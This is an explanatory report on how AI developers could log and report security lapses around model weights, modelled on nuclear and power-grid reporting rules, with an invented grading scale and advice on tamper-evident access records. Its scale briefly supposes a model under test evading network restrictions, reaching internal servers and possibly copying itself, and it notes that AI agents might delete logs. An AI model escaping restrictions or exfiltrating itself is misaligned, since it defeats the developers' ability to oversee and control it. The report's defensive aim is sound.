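# Incident self-reporting and event logging for AI developers' security lapses

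## What self-reporting is and why regulators depend on it

In self-reporting, a firm finds failures in its own protections and tells an outside authority about them. Nuclear operators, hospitals and defence contractors in the United States do this because a licence, law or contract requires it. Most of the work is internal. Staff look for weak points, record and repair what they find, and report only the serious failures to the authority.

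The same practice could apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, sketches three oversight regimes for these companies, all of which include incident reporting. Its starting point is the theft of model weights.

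### What there is to steal, and what a lapse looks like

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They are expensive to produce, but they are stored in a file that can be copied. RAND (2024) gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the file avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a competent thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

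A developer cannot take back stolen model weights, and the copy will still run even if the company changes every password. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press stories it cited concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A prompt report of a theft lets a government or a rival developer prepare, but it does not undo the theft. Most of the value of a reporting system for weights therefore has to come from reports of the failures that precede a theft.

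*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can isolate weights as a discrete digital object on secured servers, whereas the know-how behind a model sits in documents, conversations and people's heads. This helps the defender, because a company can in principle list every copy of its weights and everyone who may read each one, then check against that list.

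Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights into a cloud storage folder for an overnight test and accidentally gives all 3,000 employees read access, instead of only the eight on the team. Nobody notices for six days. A security lapse is a failure or weakness in protection, whether or not anyone exploits it, so this is one even if nobody outside the team opened the folder.

Now suppose that a script that sends shared folders to an outside supplier every night picked this one up too, and the transfer failed only because the file was too big for the supplier's disk. That is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. With a bigger disk, the weights would have left the company. Such unauthorised copying is called exfiltration, and it would have been an incident, an event in which protection was breached or harm was done.

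Whether any of this is also a violation depends on the rules in force. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, defines a violation as a failure to comply with a legally binding requirement. *Issue Screening* (2026), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, uses a separate term for a standard the plant sets for itself. This distinction matters for AI developers because, if a company's only rule about storage permissions is its own policy, the wide-open folder is a lapse but not a violation, and a log limited to violations would omit it.

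"Incident" has a second meaning in AI policy, which can cause confusion. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) uses "AI incident" for an event in which someone suffers harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. One of its examples is a chatbot that reportedly gave harmful eating advice through a US eating-disorders charity. The theft of model weights would not qualify, at least until someone used the model to hurt somebody.

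The word "log" is just as ambiguous. Computers automatically produce access records, which show, for example, that an account read a file at 02:14. The event log is the firm's running record of its own security lapses, which people write and keep for later inspection. For the folder, an entry would give the dates the permission was open, how someone found it, why it happened, what the team changed and whether the change worked. Access records can provide evidence for the entry, such as whether anyone outside the team opened the folder, but they cannot replace it, because a permission that was too wide but that nobody used leaves no suspicious reads to find.

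### Three ways a lapse comes to light

NRC inspectors sort their findings into three categories by who or what revealed the lapse. The definitions apply to other industries with little change.

A finding is "licensee-identified" (a licensee is a firm that may operate only under a licence) when it meets two conditions. Staff must have found the problem through deliberate observation or a good questioning attitude, for instance on an operator's rounds, in a drill or during an audit. They must also have entered it into the plant's corrective action programme, the system in which a firm records a problem, finds its cause, fixes it and checks the fix.

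"NRC-identified" findings are problems that inspectors found and that the plant either did not know about or had not documented. The category also includes problems that the plant found first but described or evaluated inadequately. Under such a rule, a developer that logged the open folder as a typing error without checking who had been able to read it could not expect to keep credit for finding the problem.

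Everything else is "self-revealed", meaning the problem became apparent through its effects. The NRC's examples include unplanned reactor shutdowns, obvious pipe failures and large quantities of fluid in unexpected places.

For the storage folder, the corresponding discoveries would be a routine permission review by the company's own staff, a visit from an outside auditor, and the appearance of the weights on a file-sharing site. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker for the third. A burst pipe is noticed because it floods a room, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and a foreign intelligence service that has the copy has every reason to keep quiet about it. Some thefts of weights may therefore never become apparent on their own, so the company has to rely more on its own searches than a nuclear plant does.

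Even nuclear specialists disagree about which problems a firm has discovered itself and which are "self-revealed". Under the current definitions, a valid alarm from an electronic dosimeter, the device that warns a worker of radiation, counts as self-revealed. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, objects on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. The plant chose the device, calibrated it, set the alarm threshold and trained workers to respond, so in his view the alarm is the intended result of a deliberate search and the plant should get credit for it. He would keep "self-revealed" for failures that no monitoring was meant to catch. The institute's members stand to gain from this change, because in January 2026 the Commission approved a policy under which "White" findings, the second-lowest of four grades of significance, no longer count towards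 its supervisory response to a plant if the licensee identified them.

Setting aside the interest of those who make it, the argument has some force, and it would have more at an AI company, where much of the monitoring is likely to be automated. But an alarm can also be the first sign that a barrier has already failed. A company might be alerted to overly broad folder permissions before any harm occurs, or to terabytes flowing to an unknown address while the harm is happening. It would be odd to treat these alerts alike just because both came from monitoring the company deliberately set up. If the log records which mechanism raised the alarm and how far the problem had progressed by then, later readers can decide for themselves how to distinguish such cases.

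### Why inspectors cannot do it alone

The plainest reason regulators rely on firms to report on themselves is that there are too many firms for regulators' staff to inspect. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers more than one million providers, insurers and related entities. According to Mitch and colleagues, the federal office that enforces it lost 30 percent of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had 60 investigators, or more than 16,000 entities per investigator, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. The office cannot make routine visits with so few staff, so it uses random audits, breach reports and complaints to decide where to investigate.

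A shortage of inspectors can limit oversight of frontier developers even though there are few of them. Nuclear plants are also few, and their inspectors still see only samples. The NRC allots one or two hours of direct inspection to some samples. It also tells staff to consider dropping a question when the rules are ambiguous, the answer would take considerable effort and the issue could only be of very low significance. This is a sensible use of inspectors' time, and it works because the plant has to correct every violation, including the minor ones that inspection reports do not routinely mention.

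Inspectors also arrive after a lapse has happened and see a storage folder only as it is when they visit. If its permissions were open for six days in March, an inspector who comes in June will find traces only in the access records, if the company kept them, and in whatever someone wrote down at the time.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that regulators know much less about AI systems than developers do, because agencies lack in-house experts and companies shield information as trade secrets. They compare the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget for fiscal year 2024 with a single $4 billion investment by Amazon in the AI developer Anthropic. They focus on harm from AI products in use. The knowledge gap is probably wider for security, because outsiders can try out a chatbot but cannot inspect the permissions on a company's internal storage.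 Public reporting does not close this gap. Dixon and Frase describe a volunteer-supported database that had gathered 2,813 reports on 547 AI incidents by September 2023, but every report came from a media story submitted by a member of the public, so the database misses lapses that journalists never learn about.

Overseers use firms' reports to decide where to look. Mitch and colleagues describe this as triage, in which the nuclear regulator requires licensees to report performance indicators and events that could compromise security, then aims its inspections at plants where such events recur or have a high impact. They compared eight US security regimes (they write seven in the text, but their table lists eight), and most depend to some degree on information firms supply.

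| What the regime protects | Who oversees it | How the overseer checks or compels compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Event reports and performance indicators, which steer inspections |
| Power grid (NERC standards) | NERC, an industry body, with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Mandatory standards, with penalties for firms that fall short |
| High-risk chemical sites (CFATS; legal authority expired in 2023) | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Review of each site's vulnerability assessment and security plan |
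| Classified information held by contractors (NISP) | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Extensive reports from contractors on their security procedures |
| Sensitive defence information held by contractors (DFARS) | Department of Defense | Self-attestation at first; now independent assessment for many contractors |
| Cloud services for federal agencies (FedRAMP) | General Services Administration | Automated scans for known weaknesses, with targeted follow-up |
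| Health records (HIPAA) | Office for Civil Rights, Department of Health and Human Services | Random audits, breach reports, complaints and targeted investigations |
| Payment card data (PCI DSS) | PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body | Automated scans for known weaknesses, with targeted follow-up |

None of these checks is reliable enough on its own. Some of the scanners that verify payment-card security did not consistently detect known weaknesses, and firms with serious unresolved problems still received certificates. Self-attestation, where a firm vouches for itself, also has a poor record.

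Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on how secure the covered firms are to draw firm conclusions about which approach gives the most robust security. The table is therefore not a ranking, and their evidence doesn't show, for example, that the nuclear model protects secrets better than the payment-card model. They could assess compliance, which tends to be lower when a regime's leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement is weak. But a firm can comply with every rule and still be easy to steal from, and one security expert they interviewed complained of this "check-the-box" habit. They also looked mainly at US regimes and spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies.

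### Log the minor, report the serious

Gailmard and colleagues explain that requiring companies to report every incident backfires, because broad criteria flood an agency with low-priority submissions and make the real threats harder to spot. Small failures are still worth recording, because six folders left open in a year point to a fault in how the company grants permissions, which no single case would show.

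Many reporting regimes have two levels. The firm logs and corrects every minor lapse, and keeps the entry where an inspector can read it. It reports serious events to the authority immediately or almost immediately. The US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure requires firms to report within 72 hours of becoming aware of a reportable incident, and the European Union's data protection regulation sets the same deadline for breaches of personal data. US road-safety regulators want accident data from developers of automated driving systems within a day. Nuclear security rules have more levels, with deadlines that depend on severity.

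Gailmard and colleagues would treat lesser events somewhat differently. They would make reporting mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and invite voluntary reports of the rest. Aviation has a voluntary system for near misses, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration. Voluntary reports can be compared across a whole industry, unlike logs that stay inside separate companies. But firms may not send them. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare left incidents missing. Model weight security gives another reason to keep minor entries inside each company, since a central collection of every developer's weak points would be an attractive target for theft.

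A company's internal log is of little use to a regulator unless the regulator has the right to read it and some way to tell whether it is complete. The regulator also needs a rule for which events companies should log and which they should report immediately. An open folder that nobody read belongs in the log, while weights that have left the company call for an immediate report. A nightly transfer that failed because the disk was full is harder to classify, since only luck kept anything from getting out.

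## Deciding which security events to log and which to report

The nightly transfer that failed on a full disk is hard to classify because AI companies have no rulebook for such events. For nuclear plants, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023; 10 CFR 73.1200 to 73.1215) lists the events a plant must report to the NRC by phone, the deadline for each, and the less serious events it only has to record.

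### The nuclear scale

These are the main triggers for facilities in the text in force in August 2026. Shipments of nuclear material have a parallel set.

| Time allowed | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes, by phone | The plant starts its security response to an attack that is under way or imminent, or officials warn of one within the next 12 hours |
| 1 hour, by phone | The plant has reason to believe that someone has stolen nuclear material, seriously damaged the site or interrupted a reactor by tampering, or has tried or threatened to; large quantities of explosives get past the vehicle barrier; officials warn of an attack more than 12 hours away |
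| 4 hours, by phone | An unauthorised person or contraband gets into a protected area, or someone tries to get in or bring it in; a guard's weapon goes missing there; staff find an unknown weakness that could defeat the plant's defensive strategy; the plant suspends security measures; police respond in a way likely to attract the press |
| 8 hours, by phone | A security system fails in a way that could let people or contraband in, and the plant has not covered the gap in time; someone tampers with reactor controls without interrupting normal operation |
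| 24 hours, written record only | A security system fails in the same way, but the plant covered the gap in time; more than five rounds of ammunition are lost or lying loose; any other act could reduce security below the level in the plant's approved security plan |

The 15-minute clock starts when the plant begins its response or receives the warning. The other clocks start when staff discover the event. An engineer who finds that a folder has been open for six days can still meet a 24-hour deadline counted from discovery, but has already missed one counted from the event.

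Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff's own guide to the rule for plants, *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2024), contains this mistake. In one place it counts the 24 hours from occurrence. One of its lists also allows four hours to report a stolen machine gun, but the rule allows one hour after the plant has told the federal firearms bureau. A company that gives its night shift a one-page summary of reporting duties should check the summary against the original text.

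The rule that separates eight-hour calls from log entries is the part most worth copying, because it depends on what the plant does after a failure. Suppose a camera that watches a fence dies overnight. If a guard is posted there within the time the plant's security plan allows, the plant logs the failure. If not, and an intruder could have got in unseen, the plant must call the NRC within eight hours. The guard is a compensatory measure, a temporary protection used while the normal one is broken. The rule gives plants a reason to notice failures and cover them quickly, and the NRC receives calls mainly about failures that weren't covered in time.

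In its first call about an attack, the plant need only give its name, the type of attack, and whether the attack is imminent, in progress or over. It may call the local police before making this report. It must phone again if it learns something significant. It may retract a report, giving its reasons, if the event turns out to be harmless or to need only logging.

The plant must follow up with a written report within 60 days. The report must give the time of the event and of its discovery, the equipment or procedures involved, the root cause, any human error, earlier events of the same kind and whether the fixes for those failed, and the dates of the new fixes. It must make sense to a reader who understands security but has never worked at that site. If the plant finds a mistake in the report, it must send a complete new one with the changes marked. The plant can skip the written report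 for calls it has already retracted and for some that concern only its dealings with the police.

Log entries contain nearly the same facts as reports. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping of physical security events* lets a nuclear plant keep them in a separate log or in its corrective action programme. A plant that uses the programme may split each entry so that many employees can follow the trends while only a few can read the details of a weakness. An AI company would want to split its entries in the same way.

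Some warnings involve no security failure, such as a stranger photographing a nuclear plant's gates or asking an off-duty guard how many people work nights. The plant has four hours from discovery to judge whether such behaviour is suspicious and, if so, to report it to the local police, the FBI and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in that order, and then to the local air traffic control tower if an aircraft was involved. Plants made these reports voluntarily after the attacks of September 2001, but what they sent, and how quickly, varied a great deal. The NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023), the final rule behind the present scale, made the reports compulsory on the grounds that attackers usually gather information before they strike. The agency said its inspectors would review the procedures, training and contacts behind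 a plant's decision about what was suspicious, and that it did not intend to dispute the decision itself.

Attacks on a plant's computers come under a separate rule, 10 CFR 73.77, which the NRC split off from the main draft and issued in 2015. It covers cyber events that harmed, or could have harmed, a plant's safety, security or emergency functions, with deadlines of one, four and eight hours. No plant has sent a notice under it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June 2026, plants have used the ordinary safety and security channels instead. The agency wants to abolish the separate cyber notices and have plants choose the channel by the function affected. An AI company could reasonably do the same and use one scale for thefts of its model weights, whether the thief used a stolen password or walked out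 with a disk.

### Why one deadline became several

In 1981 the NRC's guidance gave plants either one hour or 24 hours to phone in a security event. In 1987 the agency required calls within one hour for more events and replaced the 24-hour calls with log entries, which inspectors could read on site. From then on every security call was due within one hour, whether the plant had lost nuclear material or found a fault in a barrier.

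A one-hour reporting deadline is too long during an attack and needlessly short for most other events. After September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked nuclear plants to call within 15 minutes if attackers were on their way, so that it could quickly warn other plants and the Department of Homeland Security. The 2023 rule made that call compulsory and gave plants more time to report less urgent events. The NRC explained that a one-hour deadline for every event might not reflect how much each one mattered.

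Most of the 18 submissions that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received during the rulemaking were broadly supportive. However, the Nuclear Energy Institute objected to words such as "could", "may" and "is likely to", arguing that they made plants rely on subjective judgement and would cause excessive reporting. The agency refused to change them, according to its *NRC Response to Public Comments* (2022). It replied that its drafters use "must" and "shall" for commands, and use "could" or "is likely to" in guidance to express a condition or to give plants some flexibility.

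This does not fully answer the complaint, because "could" also appears in the binding text. For example, the eight-hour class covers failures that "could allow" unauthorised access. But a rule about near misses probably needs such a word, because a rule that covered only actual unauthorised access would leave out the dead camera if no intruder came.

The NRC did put the rules on phone calls and written reports in separate but adjacent sections, as the institute wanted. In *Response to Industry Concerns on Supplement to SECY-18-0058*, an NRC letter to the institute, Kock wrote that the agency had also relaxed some reporting times after public comments. Once the rule was final, plants still pointed out inconsistencies in the guidance, which the NRC revised in September 2024, and some requested exemptions from particular definitions and deadlines.

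In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended the reporting duties to plants licensed under its new framework for advanced reactors. The June proposal would mostly reduce those duties, removing the 60-day written report that follows a 15-minute or eight-hour call. The NRC reasons that after an attack its own staff would immediately follow up on site and document what happened. After an eight-hour call, inspectors can document the follow-up at their next routine visit. Public comment closed on 27 July 2026, and the text in force on 5 August still required written reports after both types of call.

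The package covers much more than reporting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, who said the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the package an attempt to save reactor owners money and said it would make plants more vulnerable to terrorists. The NRC's reasoning about written reports depends on an inspector visiting regardless. AI developers have no comparable programme of routine inspections, so anyone who applies the nuclear scale to them should keep the written follow-up.

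### A scale for model weights

A first version for AI developers could need only three grades. The company would log minor lapses within 24 hours, report more serious ones within three days, and report the worst within eight hours, all counted from discovery. The events below are invented, and no authority has adopted this grading.

| Event | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A folder of weights is open to all 3,000 employees for six days. Complete access records show that nobody outside the team read it. | Log | The company has closed the gap and can show that nobody used it |
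| An employee leaves a laptop on a train. The disk is encrypted and holds no weights, and the company cancels the laptop's access within the hour. | Log | The company covered the gap before anyone was likely to exploit it |
| A nightly script tries to send weights to a supplier and fails because the supplier's disk is full. | Report within days | Every deliberate protection failed, and other developers may run the same script |
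| A fake sign-in page captures a contractor's password. The account can reach the office network but not the weights. | Report within days | Somebody is attacking the company and may be trying the same trick elsewhere |
| The weight servers stop keeping access records for nine days before anyone notices. | Report within days | Nothing points to a theft, but the company cannot rule one out |
| An account reads a whole checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) at 3 a.m., and nobody can say why. | Report within hours | A thief would have to do exactly this, and the transfer may still be running |
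| A model under test gets round its network restrictions and logs in to an internal server. | Report within hours | The model may still be active, and other copies of it may do the same |
| A researcher finds the company's weights on a server outside the company. | Report within hours, at most one | The loss is permanent, and others need time to prepare |

Small changes in the facts can raise an event's grade. The laptop calls for a report within days if it could log in to the weight store and the company did not cancel its access until Monday. The contractor's password calls for a report within hours if the account could open the weights. The open folder goes up a grade if the access records have gaps. In each case, the company can no longer show that the weights stayed where they were. The same test helps grade the failed transfer, though not conclusively. The company can show that the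 file never arrived, which keeps the event out of the top grade, but nothing the company did stopped the transfer, so a log entry is not enough.

The night-time read will usually have an ordinary explanation, such as an engineer moving a job to new machines. Eight hours gives the company time to ask its staff before reporting. If it still has no explanation, it should report without waiting for proof. Nuclear plants must report a theft once they have "reason to believe" it happened, and they can withdraw the report if they turn out to be wrong. If withdrawing a report were difficult, companies would be tempted to keep investigating past the deadline.

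A one-hour deadline for reporting a confirmed copy matches the nuclear deadline for stolen material. The NRC's treatment of classified information is perhaps a closer parallel, because a thief can copy a document too. The June 2026 proposal would require licensees to report any actual or suspected loss or compromise of classified information within one hour of discovery and to follow up in writing within 48 hours. A written follow-up within two days is much more useful than one within 60 for finding out who else has the file. If the licensee later concludes that nothing was compromised, it would also have to report that in writing.

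A model that logs in to a server has no real nuclear counterpart. The nearest equivalent is an unauthorised person in a protected area, which must be reported within four hours. But nuclear rules can treat the intruder and the material as separate, whereas a model that reaches its own weight store is both the intruder and the material. The company should first find out whether the model copied anything, including itself, and should include the answer in its report, even if that answer is "we don't know yet".

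A duty to report suspicious activity, like the one in the nuclear industry, would supplement this scale. Suppose a stranger offers an engineer money for a diagram of the storage system, and the engineer refuses. No protection has failed, so a log of lapses would omit the offer, yet the same stranger may be writing to engineers at other companies. The police and the other developers could act on this information if they received it that week, but it would be nearly worthless in a year-end review.

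### Why weights are harder to grade than uranium

The 2023 nuclear rule also lets some licensees arm their guards with machine guns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told commenters that those licensees must count the guns every month and check serial numbers once a year. A stolen gun would be missing at the next count. But someone can steal an AI model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original files in place, so the company would not detect the theft even if it counted its weight files every hour. A count can find stray copies inside the company, but not copies outside it.

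So the events that are easiest to grade under the nuclear rule either have no equivalent for model weights or are discovered late. A licensee must report the loss of a shipment, and must report again when it recovers the material. An AI company could never report a recovery with the same confidence, because even if the police seize a thief's computer, nobody can be sure it held the only copy. The grade has to rest on indirect evidence, such as an unusual read of the weights or a gap in the access records. This is why the invented scale puts a nine-day recording failure above an open folder with good records.

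Reporting thresholds for uranium can also be set by weight. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its security reporting rules do not apply below 15 grams of uranium-235 if the uranium is enriched to 20 percent or more. The cut-off rises to 1,000 grams for enrichment between 10 and 20 percent, and to 10,000 grams for enrichment below 10 percent. File size is not a comparable measure of how much a thief has gained from stealing a model. Engineers routinely compress models to a fraction of their original size with a modest loss of quality, so a compressed copy a quarter of the original's size may have nearly all its value, while a quarter of the uncompressed file might be almost useless. A sensible rule would therefore count theft of a compressed copy as theft of the full model and leave fragments to case-by-case judgement.

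A logging rule also needs a standard that defines a lapse. A nuclear plant has a physical security plan approved by the NRC, and its log covers acts that could reduce security below the level set in the plan. The plan also sets how quickly guards must cover for a failed camera. AI developers have no binding standard for protecting weights that could serve the same purpose. If two companies each left the same kind of folder open to all their staff, only a company with a written rule about folder permissions would have a lapse to log. Its record would then look worse than the other company's, even though it had been more careful.

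### RAND's security levels as a yardstick

RAND's 2024 report on model weights contains the best-known candidate for a common standard. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, which RAND describes as roughly ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state cyber agencies, and level 5 their top-priority operations, with perhaps a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND doubted that any company could reach level 5 without government help and years of further work.

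Some developers have adopted RAND's vocabulary for security levels. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with a particular RAND level for each dangerous capability a model might acquire. The framework is a company policy, which Google DeepMind interprets itself.

The levels are awkward for grading events because they describe attackers. An engineer who finds an open folder cannot easily tell whether it has taken the company from level 3 to level 2. The levels also don't fit a model that gets around its own restrictions, since RAND had human attackers in mind. The measures RAND attached to the levels, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, are more useful to a log-keeper, though RAND called these benchmarks preliminary. If a company commits in writing to a specific set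 of measures, each shortfall is a lapse, and an outsider can check the log against the list. This would work like the nuclear security plan, except that no regulator would have approved the list.

### How low to set the bar

In 2025, Alejandro Ortega proposed another way to define an incident. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would make a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, with evidence for each specific claim. Any event that weakens one of those claims would then be an incident. Ortega was writing about models already in use, but the idea also applies to stored weights. If a company claims that only eight people can read a checkpoint, storing it in a folder open to 3,000 employees weakens that claim, even if nobody opens the folder.

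The definition is useful because it works without an industry standard and catches problems before they cause harm. It would cover a published discovery that breaks an encryption method the company uses, even if nothing has happened on the company's own systems. But the developer writes the claims, and almost nothing would weaken a vague one such as "We take appropriate steps to protect our weights." Specific claims have the opposite problem, because many small events, down to a single failed login, weaken them slightly. A company that reported every such event would send its authority the flood of trivial reports that Gailmard and colleagues warn about.

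Both faults seem manageable if a weakened claim is grounds only for logging an event. The company would report the event if the claim turned out to be false and no other protection made up for it. Under this rule, the company would log the folder without reporting it, as long as the access records were good. Someone outside the company would have to review the claims in advance and send back the vague ones, as the NRC does when it approves a plant's security plan.

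A low threshold for reports gives early warning, while a high one saves work and keeps the serious cases visible. The nuclear record gives only weak guidance on which is better. Plants had other channels for the same events, so the absence of any notice under 73.77 doesn't necessarily mean its threshold was too high. The NRC put the total cost of the 2023 rule to industry and government at about $3 million, so the burden on each plant seems small, but nuclear plants already had people on shift whose job included making such calls.

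A fairly low reporting threshold suits AI, at least at first, because the volume of reports would be manageable. If six developers each sent two reports a week, the authority would receive about 620 a year, which a small team could read. After the first year, the authority would know which kinds of event had never led to anything and could let developers log those without reporting them. A high threshold is harder to correct, because an authority that receives four reports a year learns nothing about the events just below the threshold.

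## Finding, recording and correcting lapses

A company can grade only the events that somebody notices. Handling the folder of weights left open to 3,000 employees takes nine steps. Staff detect the fault, put a compensatory measure in place, record the fault, grade it, find its cause, look for the same fault elsewhere, fix it, test the fix and close the entry. The compensatory measure comes before the search for a cause because the folder would otherwise stay open during the investigation.

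### Access records that could reveal a theft

A routine permission check can find the open folder, but only access records can show whether anyone used it. Four kinds of record matter most for model weights.

| Record | What it should contain | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of weight files | The account, the machine, the file, the number of bytes and the job that needed them | An account reads a whole checkpoint at 3 a.m. for no known job |
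| Outbound data volume | Bytes sent from each machine to each address, hour by hour | Someone is slowly copying a large file to an unfamiliar address |
| Changes of permission | Who gave access to whom, when, and the previous setting | An engineer opens a folder of weights to all staff |
| Administrator actions | New accounts, disk copies, memory dumps, changes to network limits, any pause in recording | Someone removes a protection before using the gap |

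Reads of the weights take the most work to interpret because the company's own servers read them all day, each loading a copy into memory when it starts running the model. The company has to match every read to an approved job and investigate any that don't match. File records also don't show when a thief copies the weights out of a running server's memory, so the log of administrator actions should include memory dumps.

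Permission checks can also miss accounts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees security and reliability standards for the power grid, gives power companies sample log entries in its *Self-Logging Program User Guide* (2018). In one, an analyst checked a server through its graphical interface and missed a default account that nobody had listed. A colleague found it using typed commands. An AI company that checks the storage for its model weights with only one tool could miss an account in the same way.

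Monitoring can also stop without anyone noticing. In another of the samples, an hourly upload of grid data failed at noon on 1 September 2016. A contractor had a daily checklist for catching this but did not complete it every day, and found the failure only on 5 September. The fix was an alarm that sounds when new data does not arrive. Access records need the same alarm, because they look the same when a server has stopped recording as when nobody is using it.

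### Keeping the records out of reach

Anyone who steals model weights has a reason to delete the evidence. A server's administrators can usually delete files on it, so access records stored on the same server as the weights give little protection against a dishonest administrator or a thief with an administrator's password. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a company's systems with little supervision, might also delete old records without any intent to deceive, for example when told to free up disk space.

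The company should immediately send each log record to a separate system with different administrators. The people and AI agents being monitored should be able to create records there but not change or delete them. They also shouldn't be able to read the records, which show which actions the company monitors. Each agent needs its own account, because if it works under an engineer's account, nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent or the engineer opened a file.

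Records are tamper-evident if any later change to them leaves a trace. A common method gives each record a fingerprint, a short number computed from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. If someone edits a record, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the whole file could recompute every fingerprint, so the system should send the newest one every few minutes to a place the attacker cannot reach, such as an outside auditor's server. This method exposes edits and deletions, but it cannot restore deleted records or reveal actions the system never recorded.

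### How much time a traffic cap gives

Suppose a company limits total outbound traffic from its weight servers to 20 GB a day, and a checkpoint takes up 2 TB. A thief using the entire allowance would need 100 days to copy the checkpoint out by that route, so someone who reviewed outbound traffic every week would have fourteen chances to notice.

Such a low cap suits machines that send little data. At about four bytes per token, 20 GB of text is roughly five billion tokens, which is plenty for a research team but perhaps too little for a popular chatbot. The chatbot's servers would need a higher limit, and because they also hold the weights, that limit would determine how fast a thief could steal them.

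The theft could take much less time than calculated. A compressed copy a quarter of the size would take 25 days. If the cap applied to each machine separately and the thief controlled ten of them, the compressed copy would take two and a half days. The file may also include data useful only for resuming training, which a thief can leave behind. An administrator could raise the cap, a nightly backup might use a connection the cap does not cover, and an insider could carry the weights out on a disk in an afternoon.

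The cap also doesn't stop a patient thief. If normal work uses 15 GB of the daily allowance, a thief who takes the other 5 GB can copy 2,000 GB in 400 days without ever exceeding the cap. To catch this, the company would have to notice that traffic was constantly close to the cap, or that 5 GB went to the same unfamiliar address every day.

These times also affect how long to keep access records. Some cloud services keep their standard activity history for only 90 days, so by the last day of a 100-day theft, the evidence of how it began would be gone. Three years seems a reasonable minimum for records of reads, permission changes and administrator actions. The Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear plants to keep their security event records for three years after the last entry or until the licence ends, whichever is later. Hourly traffic figures take up more space, so the company could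 reduce them to daily totals for each destination after a year or so.

AI developers should copy any access records that support a log entry and keep the copies with that entry. NERC makes power companies keep evidence for each logged violation until an overseer has verified the fix, but they may discard it if 18 months pass without a check.

### The first 24 hours

To cover the gap in the folder example, staff can remove everyone's access, including the team's, and restore the eight approved names after checking them. If an account has read a checkpoint for no known reason, staff can suspend the account and preserve its session data. If the weight servers have stopped keeping access records, staff can block outbound traffic until recording resumes. The company should agree on these measures and their time limits in advance, so the night shift can act without waking a manager for permission.

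The entry is due within 24 hours of discovery, and a company can easily dispute when discovery happened. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach, the 24 hours start when a "cognizant individual", anyone whose position, experience or training should let them understand that the problem harms security, notices it or hears about it. The agency expects plants to choose a supervisor or manager for this role and recommends naming the role in written procedures.

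An AI company that copied the definition could lose time if an engineer saw the open folder on Monday but did not tell the security team until Thursday, or if an automatic alert sat unread over a weekend. The entry should give the time of the first alert or remark as well as the official time of discovery, so that a later reader can see the delay.

Staff often won't know the cause by the deadline. The nuclear regulator advises making the entry anyway, noting that the cause is still under investigation, and adding the cause later. It asks for a good-faith effort to find the immediate cause and lets the plant decide whether to do a formal analysis. If a faulty procedure and a person's mistake both contributed, the entry should list both.

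The next step is to grade the lapse. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies through which NERC works, wants a qualified expert to do this consistently. Its *RF Risk Assessment Guidelines* (2024) list four things the expert should consider: the threats and weaknesses affecting the asset, how likely they were to cause harm, how bad that harm could have been, and what would prevent, detect and correct similar problems in future.

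For the folder, the expert would ask who could have used the access, whether anyone did, and what harm someone could do with the model. The answers should be specific to the case. NERC warns companies against copying a general statement about a standard, because a 15-megawatt wind farm and a 500-megawatt coal plant pose different risks. Similarly, a folder containing an old model the company has already published needs a different assessment from one containing its newest unreleased model.

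### From the cause to a tested fix

NERC uses the example of a contractor's key to explain how to look for a cause. Taking the key away deals only with the symptom. Repeatedly asking why reveals that the site controlled its keys badly because its system was antiquated, and that it had that system because of a merger. The useful remedy may be to replace the old systems at every site that came with the merger.

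Investigations can easily stop too early, at "human error". Horton, in *Self-Reporting Best Practices*, a presentation for Texas power companies, calls it "often the first why" but "rarely the last why". If an engineer chose the wrong setting for a folder, the setting may have been the default, the screen may have given no warning, or nobody may have been responsible for the template. Any of these would leave the next engineer prone to the same mistake.

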